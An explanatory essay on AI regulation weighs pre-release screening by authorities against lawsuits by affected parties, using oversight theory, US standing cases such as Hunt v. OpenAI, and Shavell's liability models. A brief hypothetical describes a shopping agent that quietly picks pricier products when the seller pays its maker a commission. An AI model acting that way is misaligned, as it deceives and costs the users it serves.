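# Which AI risks regulators should screen themselves and which to leave to affected parties

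## Two ways of catching a harm: official screening and challenge by those affected

A general-purpose AI model is software that one company trains and many others build into their own products, such as chatbots, search tools and programs that rank job applications. It can harm people in different ways. In reply to a stranger's question, it may generate a false statement that a named accountant went to prison for fraud. When an employer uses it to rank applicants, it may give lower scores to people from certain districts for no good reason. Someone who wants to black out a city may use it to find a weakness in the power grid's control software.

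A government that decides what to check before an AI system goes on sale, and what to leave to the courts, is relying on a guess about who will object to each of these harms. The accountant will object once a client shows him the text, because he knows what it alleges and whose product generated it, has a livelihood to protect, and can hire a lawyer. The applicants have just as good a grievance, but none of them knows it, because each rejection looks like any other and only somebody who can compare hundreds of files can see the pattern. In the power grid case, hardly anyone outside the company that trained the model has anything to object to until the blackout happens. Many people will have a complaint afterwards, but too late to prevent it.

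Screening is a check that a public authority makes on its own initiative, usually before a product's release. A challenge is an objection or lawsuit that starts only when a private party, the challenger, brings it. The challenger can be a person, company or group, but must have the knowledge, motive, legal right and means to act. Lawyers call this legal right standing. Courts usually grant it only to people with a concrete injury of their own, so a citizen who merely disapproves of an AI company generally cannot sue it. Many challenges to harmful products rest on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

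With AI, the duty may fall on more than one company. The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision, as an employer does when it uses a model to rank job applicants. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and much of the worry about attacks on infrastructure concerns them.

### Who starts the check, and when

Checks on harm differ in who starts them and when. Writers on AI law often run these two questions together by contrasting regulation "ex ante", before the harm happens, with liability "ex post", after it has happened. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski 2023) frames lawmakers' choice in roughly this way. The economist Steven Shavell kept the questions separate. After comparing liability and regulation by four factors in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he sorted enforcement methods in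 *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993) by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts, and who acts. The last two criteria give four combinations, all in everyday use.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **An authority starts the check** | Medicine approval: a company may not sell a drug until an authority has accepted the evidence for it | Product recall: an authority orders a dangerous product off the market |
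| **A private party starts it** | Trade mark opposition: the owner of an earlier mark objects before the office registers a similar one | Injury lawsuit: a person whom a product has hurt sues for damages |

The reasons for acting early are different from the reasons for involving an authority. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention is worth most when a harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for anyone to respond. Their examples include an attack on critical infrastructure as a fast harm and the long-term effects of a biased loan system as a slow one. Whether victims will come forward is a separate question from timing, as the case of the rejected applicants shows. None of them will sue, so somebody else has to look for the harm. But the harm builds up over months, and an inspector who opened the employer's records in the second month could still stop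 most of it. The lack of a challenger is a reason for an authority to act, but it is not enough to show that the authority must approve the software before release. The power grid needs a check that is both official and early.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the stage that a legal rule targets from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. Either can fall at one of three stages: before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. A rule might restrict the data on which a lender trains its credit model, while the regulator checks for violations only once the model is in use. A demand to "regulate before release" can therefore mean setting rules for what happens before release or checking compliance before release, and the two impose very different burdens.

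Liability belongs in more than one column of the table. As Curl and Rozenshtein note, a damages award compensates people after a harm, and the prospect of paying one gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. But that prospect deters a company only if it expects to be sued. If an employer's rejected applicants never learn that they were harmed, they won't seek compensation, and liability gives the employer no extra reason to take care.

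Screening for every harm would have drawbacks beyond the examiners' salaries. Kaminski observes that advance regulation of risk typically does not compensate injured people, deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify, and, in the light form that lawmakers have mostly chosen for AI, lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. An examiner working before release has to guess what will go wrong, without the facts about a particular person's injury that a court learns in a defamation case. The two methods also differ in who pays first. Developers initially pay the costs of compliance and tend to pass them on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss and then has to recover it.

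### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists commonly distinguish between looking for trouble and waiting to hear about it. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked how the United States Congress controls the executive agencies that carry out its laws. Congress seemed to put little effort into oversight, which one scholar in the 1960s had called a neglected function. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of oversight.

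They called that kind the police patrol. Congress, on its own initiative, examines a sample of what an agency does to find violations and, because agencies know it is watching, to discourage others. The alternative is the fire alarm, in which Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of not following the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson 2003) quotes a passage in which Congress places "fire-alarm boxes on street corners" and sometimes sends out its own fire engine when somebody pulls one.

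The case for alarms starts from what legislators want, as Magazinnik explains in *The Bureaucracy*, a 2020 lecture at MIT. Members of Congress seek re-election, so they look for credit and avoid blame. A patrol requires them to spend time reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, and much of this effort goes into decisions that bother no voter. With alarms, interest groups do the watching, and Congress looks only into matters that its constituents care about. Since this oversight takes almost no effort from legislators and is politically rewarding, they have no reason to neglect it. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the agencies were highly accountable.

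The argument applies fairly well to products, with a regulator in the place of Congress, a company in the place of the agency, and the injured person raising the alarm. No regulator could read everything a popular chatbot generates, but its users collectively do, at no cost to the regulator. The accountant will report the sentence about himself more energetically than any official would.

The argument explains why overseers prefer alarms and shows that alarms direct attention to where complaints are, but it leaves open whether the harm is there too. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when their political overseers rely on coarse signals from the media, interest groups and unhappy constituents to follow a complicated field, which AI surely is. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, also points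 out that the people who sound an alarm are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

Bawn was commenting on Arthur Lupia and McCubbins's answer to that problem. In their model, a report can be believable because the sender had to give something up to make it, because the sender faces a penalty for lying, or because the listener knows that the sender wants the same thing. A lawsuit meets the first two conditions, since it costs the claimant money and courts punish false evidence, while an angry message to a regulator meets neither. That doesn't seem to me enough reason to dismiss complaints, which may still help an inspector decide where to look, but it does explain why a legal challenge can carry more weight.

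Legislators' preference for alarms can also change. Johnson reports later data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach showing that patrols had become more common than responses to alarms, at least in the areas of domestic policy he studied. Aberbach's explanation was that voters had grown distrustful of government, so members of Congress could now earn credit by looking for problems. If he is right, legislators choose patrols when doing so earns them credit with voters, and there is little assurance that they will choose patrols for harms no voter has noticed.

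### When nobody is near the alarm

Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody is able to raise the alarm. According to Magazinnik, Congress has to supply access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help for people who need to act together. Outsiders must also be able to see what is going on, which is difficult when the subject is secret intelligence. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, argue that the alarm model is flawed in this field because Congress has few outsiders on whom it can rely. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told them that "intelligence is a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch nearly everything else the federal government does. He contrasted it with the trouble at the Walter Reed military hospital, which *Washington Post* reporters had brought to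 light. The political scientist Amy Zegart likewise told Good Authority that Congress has to manage alone on intelligence, whereas think tanks and interest groups fill the gaps in its knowledge in other fields.

Abuses did occasionally come to light. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring international calls and emails without warrants, and Congress and the public then scrutinized the program. But the disclosure depended on government insiders who were willing to leak, and Grossman and Simon describe how harshly officials treated leakers. An overseer who waits for leaks will learn of some abuses late and will never learn of others.

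This failure is hard to notice because a regulator who receives no complaints about hiring software cannot tell whether the software is fair or the applicants do not know that a model scored them. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, similarly warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that unless developers of frontier models have a duty to report serious incidents, regulators may fail to enforce the law because they do not know that a danger exists. Such a duty relies on the company to report itself, so it helps only when the company recognises an incident and the legal definition covers it.

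The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains both methods. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the first draft gave neither individuals nor consumer groups a right to complain to the market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale. Under the final law, citizens can complain to those authorities, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer to the EU's AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists these channels along with protected whistleblowers and alerts from a scientific panel, and also covers the authorities' powers to investigate on their own initiative.

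A right to complain is of some use to the accountant but very little to the applicant, who has nothing to put in the complaint. Someone also has to act on complaints. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that EU law required authorities only to handle complaints competently and weigh them like other information. They also noted that data protection law, under which people could already complain, suffered from "inaction and paralysis".

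For each harm an AI system might do, a regulator needs to know whether someone would notice it and could act in time. If so, leaving the matter to that person may well be cheaper and better informed than an official check. If not, the regulator has to decide whether to look for the harm or change the law so that someone else can.

### Sorting harms instead of products

Lawmakers tend to ask this question about whole products or about AI in general. State legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and the press describes them all as "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerns bias in automated decisions, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The Colorado law is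 meant to protect people subject to those decisions, and the other two are meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet harmed anyone. The label "AI" therefore gives no indication of whether anybody would have sued without the law.

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend starting from the harm, and they sort AI harms into six groups: disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm. That is a better starting point, but the groups are still too wide for finding a challenger. Each harm has to be described narrowly enough to identify who would suffer it. For example, when Donald Trump's campaign circulated disinformation in 2024 in the form of AI-generated images that showed Taylor Swift as a supporter, Swift was the obvious person to object. But disinformation also includes what researchers call the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss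 genuine recordings as fake because they know how easy faking has become. This harms public debate but no one in particular. Security threats vary in the same way, from a flaw that lets a thief copy one user's chatbot history to an attack on the power grid.

Sorting harms determines what examiners should look for and what they can leave alone, even though an authority can only hold back a whole product, not a single harm. For the model described at the start, examiners might test before release how far it helps with attacks on infrastructure, inspect the employer's rankings once the system is running, and leave the false statement about the accountant to him and his lawyer. If a regulator classed the whole model by its worst harm, it would put effort into protecting the accountant's reputation, which he can protect better himself. If it classed the model by the harm that is easiest to take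 to court, protecting the power grid would be left to lawsuits.

Sorting by harm also affects which company the authority should examine. Curl and Rozenshtein compare an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine around it. Before anyone buys access, the developer can test how well its model answers questions about grid control software, but it cannot measure how an employer it doesn't know will use the model's scores.

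## Testing whether a harm has a challenger

A harm has a challenger only if somebody can get all the way from suffering it to a court's decision about it. Seven things can stop them, and a regulator can ask about each in turn:

1. Notice: does the victim know about the harm?
2. Tracing: can the victim connect it to a particular system and a particular company?
3. Stake: is the likely gain from acting larger than the cost?
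4. Standing: does the law let this victim bring the case?
5. Ability to pay: could the defendant pay what a court would award?
6. Timing: can the challenge come before the harm is irreversible?
7. Staying power: will the challenger see the case through, or will the company buy them off?

Failing one of the seven steps is often enough to end a challenge, so harms that look easy to contest may go uncontested. If victims have an 80 percent chance of clearing each step once they have cleared the ones before it, only about 21 percent will clear all seven (0.8 to the seventh power).

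### Noticing the harm and tracing it

A shopping agent, a program that compares products and buys them for its user, might pick a slightly more expensive product whenever the seller pays a commission to the company behind the agent. Each purchase would look reasonable, and users would have to compare their purchases with thousands of other people's to discover that the agent had cost them $2 too much. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harms of this kind, which build up over many interactions without crossing a detectable threshold, stay invisible unless someone keeps records that connect the interactions. A regulator should assume that victims won't notice a harm if detecting it requires data about other people or records that only the company holds.

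A victim who only suspects harm is hardly better off. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government intercept international communications. As Schwartz recounts in *Privacy Standing*, they could not prove that the government had intercepted any of theirs, because it keeps such surveillance secret, and the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they lacked standing to sue. Just over three months later, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, which revealed widespread surveillance under the same law. In a Swedish case in 2021, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights did not require such proof, because producing it would be "an almost impossible task". A job applicant who suspects an employer's software is in much the same position as the people who lost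 in *Clapper*, because the evidence is in the employer's files.

Victims who know about a harm must still connect it to a defendant. Courts usually require "but-for" causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, find that AI harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and that several actors share responsibility. A developer's many choices about training data, human feedback and filters jointly shape every output, so a claimant can rarely show a court a single defect, such as a cracked brake disc in a car. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), proving that one design choice caused one harmful output requires, at a minimum, the expertise and money to audit how a model's outputs depend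 on its inputs, and ideally access to the company's own systems.

Finding the right company can be just as hard. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a few models underlie products in health care, finance and education. A fault in one model can spread to every product built on it, yet developers, deployers and hosting companies share little information with one another. The victim of a faked photograph may never learn which model generated it, because people can remove or forge the watermarks that would identify the model. When harm arises from how several companies' agents interact, no single company made the combined system, and each agent may have worked as its maker intended.

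The obstacle seems to be evidence more than jurors' attitudes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants in its experiments tended to see the developer as a strong cause, which significantly reduced the causal role they attributed to the human user. But a claimant needs evidence of causation before a jury can weigh it. Tracing a harm to its cause will probably fail when several companies can plausibly blame each other and hold the records that would settle the matter.

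### The decision to sue

Suppose a victim knows what happened and who did it. Whether suing is worthwhile then depends on three numbers: the chance of winning (p), the award (A) and the victim's own cost of bringing the case (c). A party who cares only about money sues when

p × A > c

If a case costs $100,000 to bring and has an even chance of success, the smallest loss worth suing over is $200,000, the cost divided by the chance of winning. A company that lost $2 million because an AI agent deleted its customer database would sue, since its expected award is $1 million, ten times the cost. A user whose shopping agent wasted $2 would lose $48 by suing, even if the claim cost only $50 to file and was certain to succeed. With the same even odds, a small-claims procedure that cost $200 would lower the threshold to $400, still far more than $2.

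The example assumes that each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States. Where the loser pays both sides' costs, the condition becomes p × A > (1 − p) × (both sides' costs). This rule helps people with small but very strong claims, but the $2 loss is still too small to sue over. If each side spends $100,000, a user with a 99 percent chance of winning has an expected gain of $1.98 and an expected cost of $2,000.

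Now suppose the shopping agent has five million users and each has lost $2. Together they have lost $10 million, five times as much as the company with the deleted database. A joint lawsuit with an even chance of success would be worth $5 million to them and would cost $1 million, or 20 cents per user.

They still might not do it, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the lawsuit succeeds, the company will fix the agent for everybody, including users who paid nothing, and one person's 20 cents makes no difference to whether the lawsuit happens. Each user therefore does better by keeping the money and hoping that others pay, which economists call free riding. If everyone does this, there is no lawsuit. Olson concluded that large groups generally fail to pursue their common interest unless somebody compels the members to contribute or rewards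 those who do. Small groups manage better because one member's share can be large enough to justify paying for everyone. If a single retail chain had suffered $3 million of the $10 million loss, its own expected award of $1.5 million would cover the cost of the lawsuit, and the other victims could benefit without paying.

Most diffuse harms from AI are of the large-group kind. Companies face the same problem with prevention. Testing how agents from different makers behave together would benefit the whole market, but the company that does the testing bears the cost. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* therefore finds that investing nothing is individually rational unless the law requires more. The answer to the stake question is no when the typical victim's loss is smaller than the cost of acting and no single victim has lost a great deal.

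#### When the private motive differs from the public benefit

The formula predicts whether somebody will sue, but not whether the public gains from the lawsuit. *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) compares the two, and *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) generalises the point. People who sue ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which makes them too willing to sue. They also ignore the effect of lawsuits on how careful companies are, which can make them too reluctant. Either effect can be larger, so there may be too many lawsuits or too few.

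Too few people may sue when a lawsuit costs more than each of them lost. Suppose a flaw in a tax chatbot costs each of 1,000 customers $2,000, a total of $2 million, and the developer could have fixed it for $200,000. Suing would cost each customer $10,000, so nobody sues, and the developer has no financial reason to pay for the fix. If suing cost less than $2,000, the developer would spend $200,000 to avoid paying $2 million, and hardly anyone would need to go to court.

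A victim can also have reason to sue when the lawsuit won't make anyone safer. Suppose a product causes a $100,000 loss that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and the law makes the company pay whether or not it was at fault. The victim spends $20,000 to collect the $100,000, and the company spends $20,000 on its defence. The lawsuit costs $40,000 in total and makes future products no safer. Compensating the victim has some value, but insurance could often have done it at a lower cost.

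The first case is probably more common for AI, because one change to a widely used model can protect millions of people, while each claimant considers only their own loss. So if a regulator finds that victims have enough at stake, it can expect lawsuits, but it still has to ask whether they will lead to the right amount of care.

### Standing and the problem of mere risk

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". As Schwartz observes, it never uses the word "standing", but the Supreme Court has derived a three-part test for standing from those two words. The claimant must have suffered an "injury in fact" that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to what the defendant did, and a court must be able to remedy it.

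*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) is the standard authority for this test. An environmental group contested a rule that freed US agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two of its members swore that they had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and intended to return, but they had no definite plans. The Court held that intending to go back "some day" did not make their injury imminent. The Endangered Species Act allowed any person to sue, but this did not change the result, because the general interest everyone has in the government obeying the law is not a personal injury.

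*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) dealt with people exposed to a risk. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A class of 8,185 people sued. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert on file, but no outside business had received it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 to claim damages for the alerts. Schwartz quotes the Court's rule as "No concrete harm, no standing." The Court held that a mere risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages.

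This matters a great deal for AI because many worries about it concern harms that have not happened yet. Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, describes how *TransUnion* affected another law meant to prevent harm. In 2003 Congress barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt, and let customers claim up to $1,000 for a violation without proving any loss. The Federal Trade Commission is unlikely to find these receipts itself, so the payment rewarded customers who noticed violations. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to hear such a claim has said that customers have no injury if nobody has misused their card number. Some state courts still accept claims that federal courts refuse, but Beske finds that many more states are moving towards the federal standard.

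A statute and a commercial interest may not be enough for standing either. The news organisations Raw Story and AlterNet, which had published more than 400,000 articles, sued OpenAI under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports that a federal court held they lacked standing to seek damages or an injunction, and refused to let them amend the complaint. They asked the court to reconsider in a *Notice of Motion* (2025).

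Claimants also cannot rely on somebody else's injury. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a man sued on behalf of four "entities" that he said he had identified, asking the Vermont Superior Court to stop OpenAI from altering its model. The court refused, citing *Lujan*. Claimants are likely to lack standing when a harm falls on everyone alike, when it is still only a risk, or when someone else suffers it.

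### Hunt v. OpenAI

A lawsuit in Hawaii faced all of these difficulties. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in the state, sued OpenAI on May 6, 2025, representing himself. He had already failed to get safety legislation passed there. He wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

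Hunt asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures, in effect a form of approval regulation imposed at the request of one resident. His amended complaint described threats to professional jobs, tourism, small businesses, infrastructure, Hawaiian language and culture, and democracy. It made five claims under state law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design.

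OpenAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. According to the regulatory news service MLex, in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), the company argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that Hunt's complaints were policy issues no court could resolve.

The federal district court dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on September 17, 2025. In its order, the court italicized the verbs in the complaint's claims that jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that they "might" affect defence infrastructure. Under the standard the court took from *Clapper*, a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and these injuries were only possible if many other uncertain events happened first. Hunt had also failed to show that the risks would affect him differently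 from any other resident of Hawaii.

He answered that last point by citing his "specialized knowledge and expertise" in AI safety and his years of advocacy, and he argued that Hawaii's supreme court accepts expertise and long involvement in a public issue as grounds for standing. The federal court replied that its own rules are stricter. It cited an earlier case in which a man's computer expertise had not given him the right to sue, and *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which a long-standing concern for nature had not been enough. It also quoted a California judge who had told other people suing OpenAI over dangers to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

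Hunt noticed the risk, understood it and was willing to work on it for years. An agency would look for those qualities in an examiner, but under this part of the ruling they did not give Hunt standing without a personal injury.

The court also found that an order against OpenAI alone would not have remedied the problem, because other companies could have kept operating comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases even though regulation would have solved only part of the problem. The District Court found that case different because Congress had authorised that type of challenge, while no statute gave Hunt similar authorisation.

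The court dismissed the public trust claim for good, because that doctrine binds the state and not private companies. It gave Hunt until October 8 to amend his other four claims. The legal news service Mealey's reports in *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) that he filed a new complaint and again asked for an order to stop OpenAI from operating in the state, and that on October 9 the judge told the company to respond. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI repeated the two arguments that had won in September: possible future harms are not an injury, and shutting out one company would not cure them.

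Hunt had difficulty partly because he was a private person in a federal court. The *Complaint* (2026) that Florida's attorney general filed against OpenAI in June 2026 also raised public nuisance, but on behalf of a state and in that state's own court.

### Money, time and persistence

A claimant who wins collects the lesser of the award and what the defendant can pay. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in assets and insurance sells an AI controller that causes a $300 million explosion at a chemical plant. The victims will recover less than 2% of their losses. The start-up is judgment-proof for most of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $300 million accident than a $5 million one.

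Rules that place responsibility fairly can make this worse. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that when someone removes the safety guardrails from a developer's model, the developer should be less liable and the deployer or user more liable. The person who removed the guardrails is surely more to blame, but probably has less money than the developer. To judge ability to pay, a regulator has to compare the worst plausible damage with the assets and insurance of whoever the law would hold responsible.

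Timing matters most for harms that money cannot undo. Courts can act fast when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it again to plan threats. She could name the man, the account and the threat, and the following week a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

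Nobody can do that for an attack on the power grid by an unknown person using a model that is about to go on sale. Before the attack, residents face only the kind of risk that was not enough in *Hunt*, so under the law of standing they can usually sue only once a sudden catastrophe can no longer be stopped. Repairs after release are an unreliable substitute, because Bengio and colleagues report that fixing a deployed model disrupts the services that depend on it and that the measures available by then have limited effect. If nobody could name the victim and the danger beforehand, the answer to the timing question is no.

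Some challengers give up or settle. The parties in *Garcia v. Character AI*, a wrongful-death case over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged self-harm, have agreed to settle, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that a Californian who wanted to sue on behalf of many users withdrew his case. If 1,000 people have similar claims of $100,000, a company may pay the first claimant several times that amount to avoid a ruling that the other 999 could use, and the claimant would have good reason to accept. The payment still deters the company somewhat, but other victims get neither the ruling nor the evidence, and the product may stay as it is. Patent challengers have often faced such offers. A company is likely to pay a challenger to drop a case when a public defeat would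 cost it far more than the claimant could win.

### Three harms compared

The accountant, the job applicants and the power grid give very different answers to the seven questions under present US law.

| | False statement about an accountant | Biased ranking of job applicants | Attack on the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, once a client shows him | No | Only when the power fails |
| Tracing | Yes, if he keeps a copy of the answer | Only with the employer's records | Doubtful: the attacker may have used several tools |
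| Stake | Large if he loses clients | Often small next to the cost of proving bias | Large for a hospital or factory, small for most homes |
| Standing | Yes, if others read the statement | Yes, for an applicant who can show unfair rejection | Not before the attack |
| Ability to pay | Yes, for a large developer | Usually | The attacker no, the developer perhaps only in part |
| Timing | Good enough: a correction limits the damage | Good enough, if somebody notices early | No |
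| Staying power | He may settle, but his own harm ends | An applicant may settle and leave the ranking in use | Any case comes too late to prevent the blackout |

### Can a legislature choose the answers?

Several of these answers depend on laws that legislatures can change, because legislatures create rights to sue and set how much claimants can win. Even in *Lujan*, as Beske points out, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can let people sue over real injuries for which nobody could sue before. The test therefore looks open to manipulation. A government that did not want to regulate could create a right to sue that hardly anyone would use, then claim that the harm had a challenger. A government that wanted to license every model could deny victims a claim and cite the lack of lawsuits as proof that only officials can help.

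Judges have a similar freedom, if Schwartz is right that the Supreme Court adjusts standing doctrine to suit the litigants it favours. In *Clapper*, the Court denied standing to lawyers who feared surveillance because they were already talking to its likely targets. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), it accepted the standing of a web designer who had never made a wedding website but worried that Colorado would force her to make one for a same-sex couple, although her fear was no better founded than theirs.

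Because the answers can change, a bare statement that a harm "has a challenger" deserves suspicion. Seven separate answers are harder to abuse. For example, a new right to sue over biased hiring software would change the answer on standing, where applicants already had little trouble, but anyone could see that they still would not notice the bias. The separate answers also show which obstacle a law would have to remove. For the applicants, a law would have to ensure that they are told software ranked them and can access the records. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes easing the problem of proof by making the company show that it took adequate care. People in Hunt's position lack a right granted by statute, as the court's treatment of *Massachusetts v. EPA* indicates, although *TransUnion* limits what Congress can achieve by paying people to sue over risks.

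Other obstacles cannot be removed by legislation. Nobody can identify the victims of a blackout before it happens, and afterwards it is too late to prevent it. A law could let a public-interest group contest a model's release in advance, but the group would first need to know what the model can do, and before release only people with access to it can find out.

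## Weighing screening against challenge with numbers

For many harms, the answers to the seven questions fall between yes and no. For example, two in three victims might sue, and the company might be able to pay most of what it owed them. An official check has weaknesses too, since one rule for a whole industry is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Steven Shavell worked out how to compare the two methods in two 1984 papers, one in words and one in mathematics.

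### Four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell named four factors: how much the authority and the private parties each know about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. Five of the seven questions (notice, tracing, stake, standing and staying power) affect the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Timing matters less here because the prospect of a lawsuit affects companies before any harm occurs.

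People who create a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. In Shavell's example, someone who cuts down a tree in his backyard knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. But anyone can see the danger of carrying explosives through a tunnel, and for some health risks the regulator has better experts.

Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) applied the four factors to OpenAI's chatbot, mainly through the example of a lawyer whose client suffers because the chatbot invented a source. Sarel found that knowledge and administrative cost favour liability, as does ability to pay if the developer is rich enough, while only the chance of escaping a lawsuit favours regulation. Developers know more than regulators about the precautions they could take, and a regulator in one country would struggle to control a service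 whose developer can move its servers abroad.

That result depends heavily on the choice of harm. An attack on the power grid could cause damage worth more than any developer owns, and the developer may not know the risk well. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that society relies on frontier developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. A developer has better access to the facts, but it knows more only if it investigates. Ramakrishnan therefore wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that it does.

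### What society wants and what the company wants

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, turned three of the factors into a formula and left out administrative cost. A company spends x on care, such as testing its product. The probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as the company spends more, and an accident does harm h. Society wants the total of the two costs to be as small as possible:

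x + p(x)h

The second term is the expected harm, so a 1% chance of a $10 million accident counts as $100,000. The company should keep spending until another dollar of care would reduce the expected harm by only a dollar.

The company's own costs are different. Victims sue with probability q, and they cannot collect more than the company's assets, y. Left to itself, the company chooses x to minimise

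x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company has $80 million, and the chance of a lawsuit is 90%. The company will take as much care as if the harm were $72 million. If a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, its costs are the same as society's, and it takes the ideal amount of care without an official having to work out what that is.

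A regulator can require care directly, so the chance of a lawsuit and the company's assets don't matter. But Shavell assumed that the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do and so must set one standard for all. The best uniform standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a company posing the average harm. Companies with less dangerous products then spend too much on care and those with more dangerous products too little.

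The standard therefore works better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, companies have few assets, or companies are much alike. Because of the last condition, standards probably suit the few developers of frontier models better than the thousands of deployers who put those models to very different uses.

### Shavell's example

The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company, with every thousand-dollar amount in that range equally common. The figures fit the function p(x) = e^(−0.1x), where p is the probability of an accident and x is the dollars spent on care, so each extra $10 of care cuts the probability by about 63%. Ideal spending on care runs from $69 for the least dangerous company to $92 for the most dangerous,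 and the best single standard for all companies is $86.12.

Shavell then tried three combinations of assets and chance of a lawsuit. The costs below follow from the same function and include care and expected harm, rounded to the nearest ten cents. The ideal would cost $94.60 per company, and the $86.12 standard alone costs $96.10.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Cost per company with liability alone | Best arrangement |
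|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.70 | Liability and a standard of $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $96.20 | Liability and a standard of $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.40 | The standard of $86.12, with nothing gained from liability |

Shavell ranked liability alone above the standard alone in the second case too, but the function makes it practically a tie.

The best standard is lower when companies also face lawsuits. If the standard were the only control, lowering it would let every company cut its spending. With liability, only the less dangerous companies cut theirs, and they were spending too much. In the first case, the $70 standard affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits leads all the others to spend more than $70. In the third case, the threat is too weak to push any company above $86.12, so lowering the standard would only reduce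 care.

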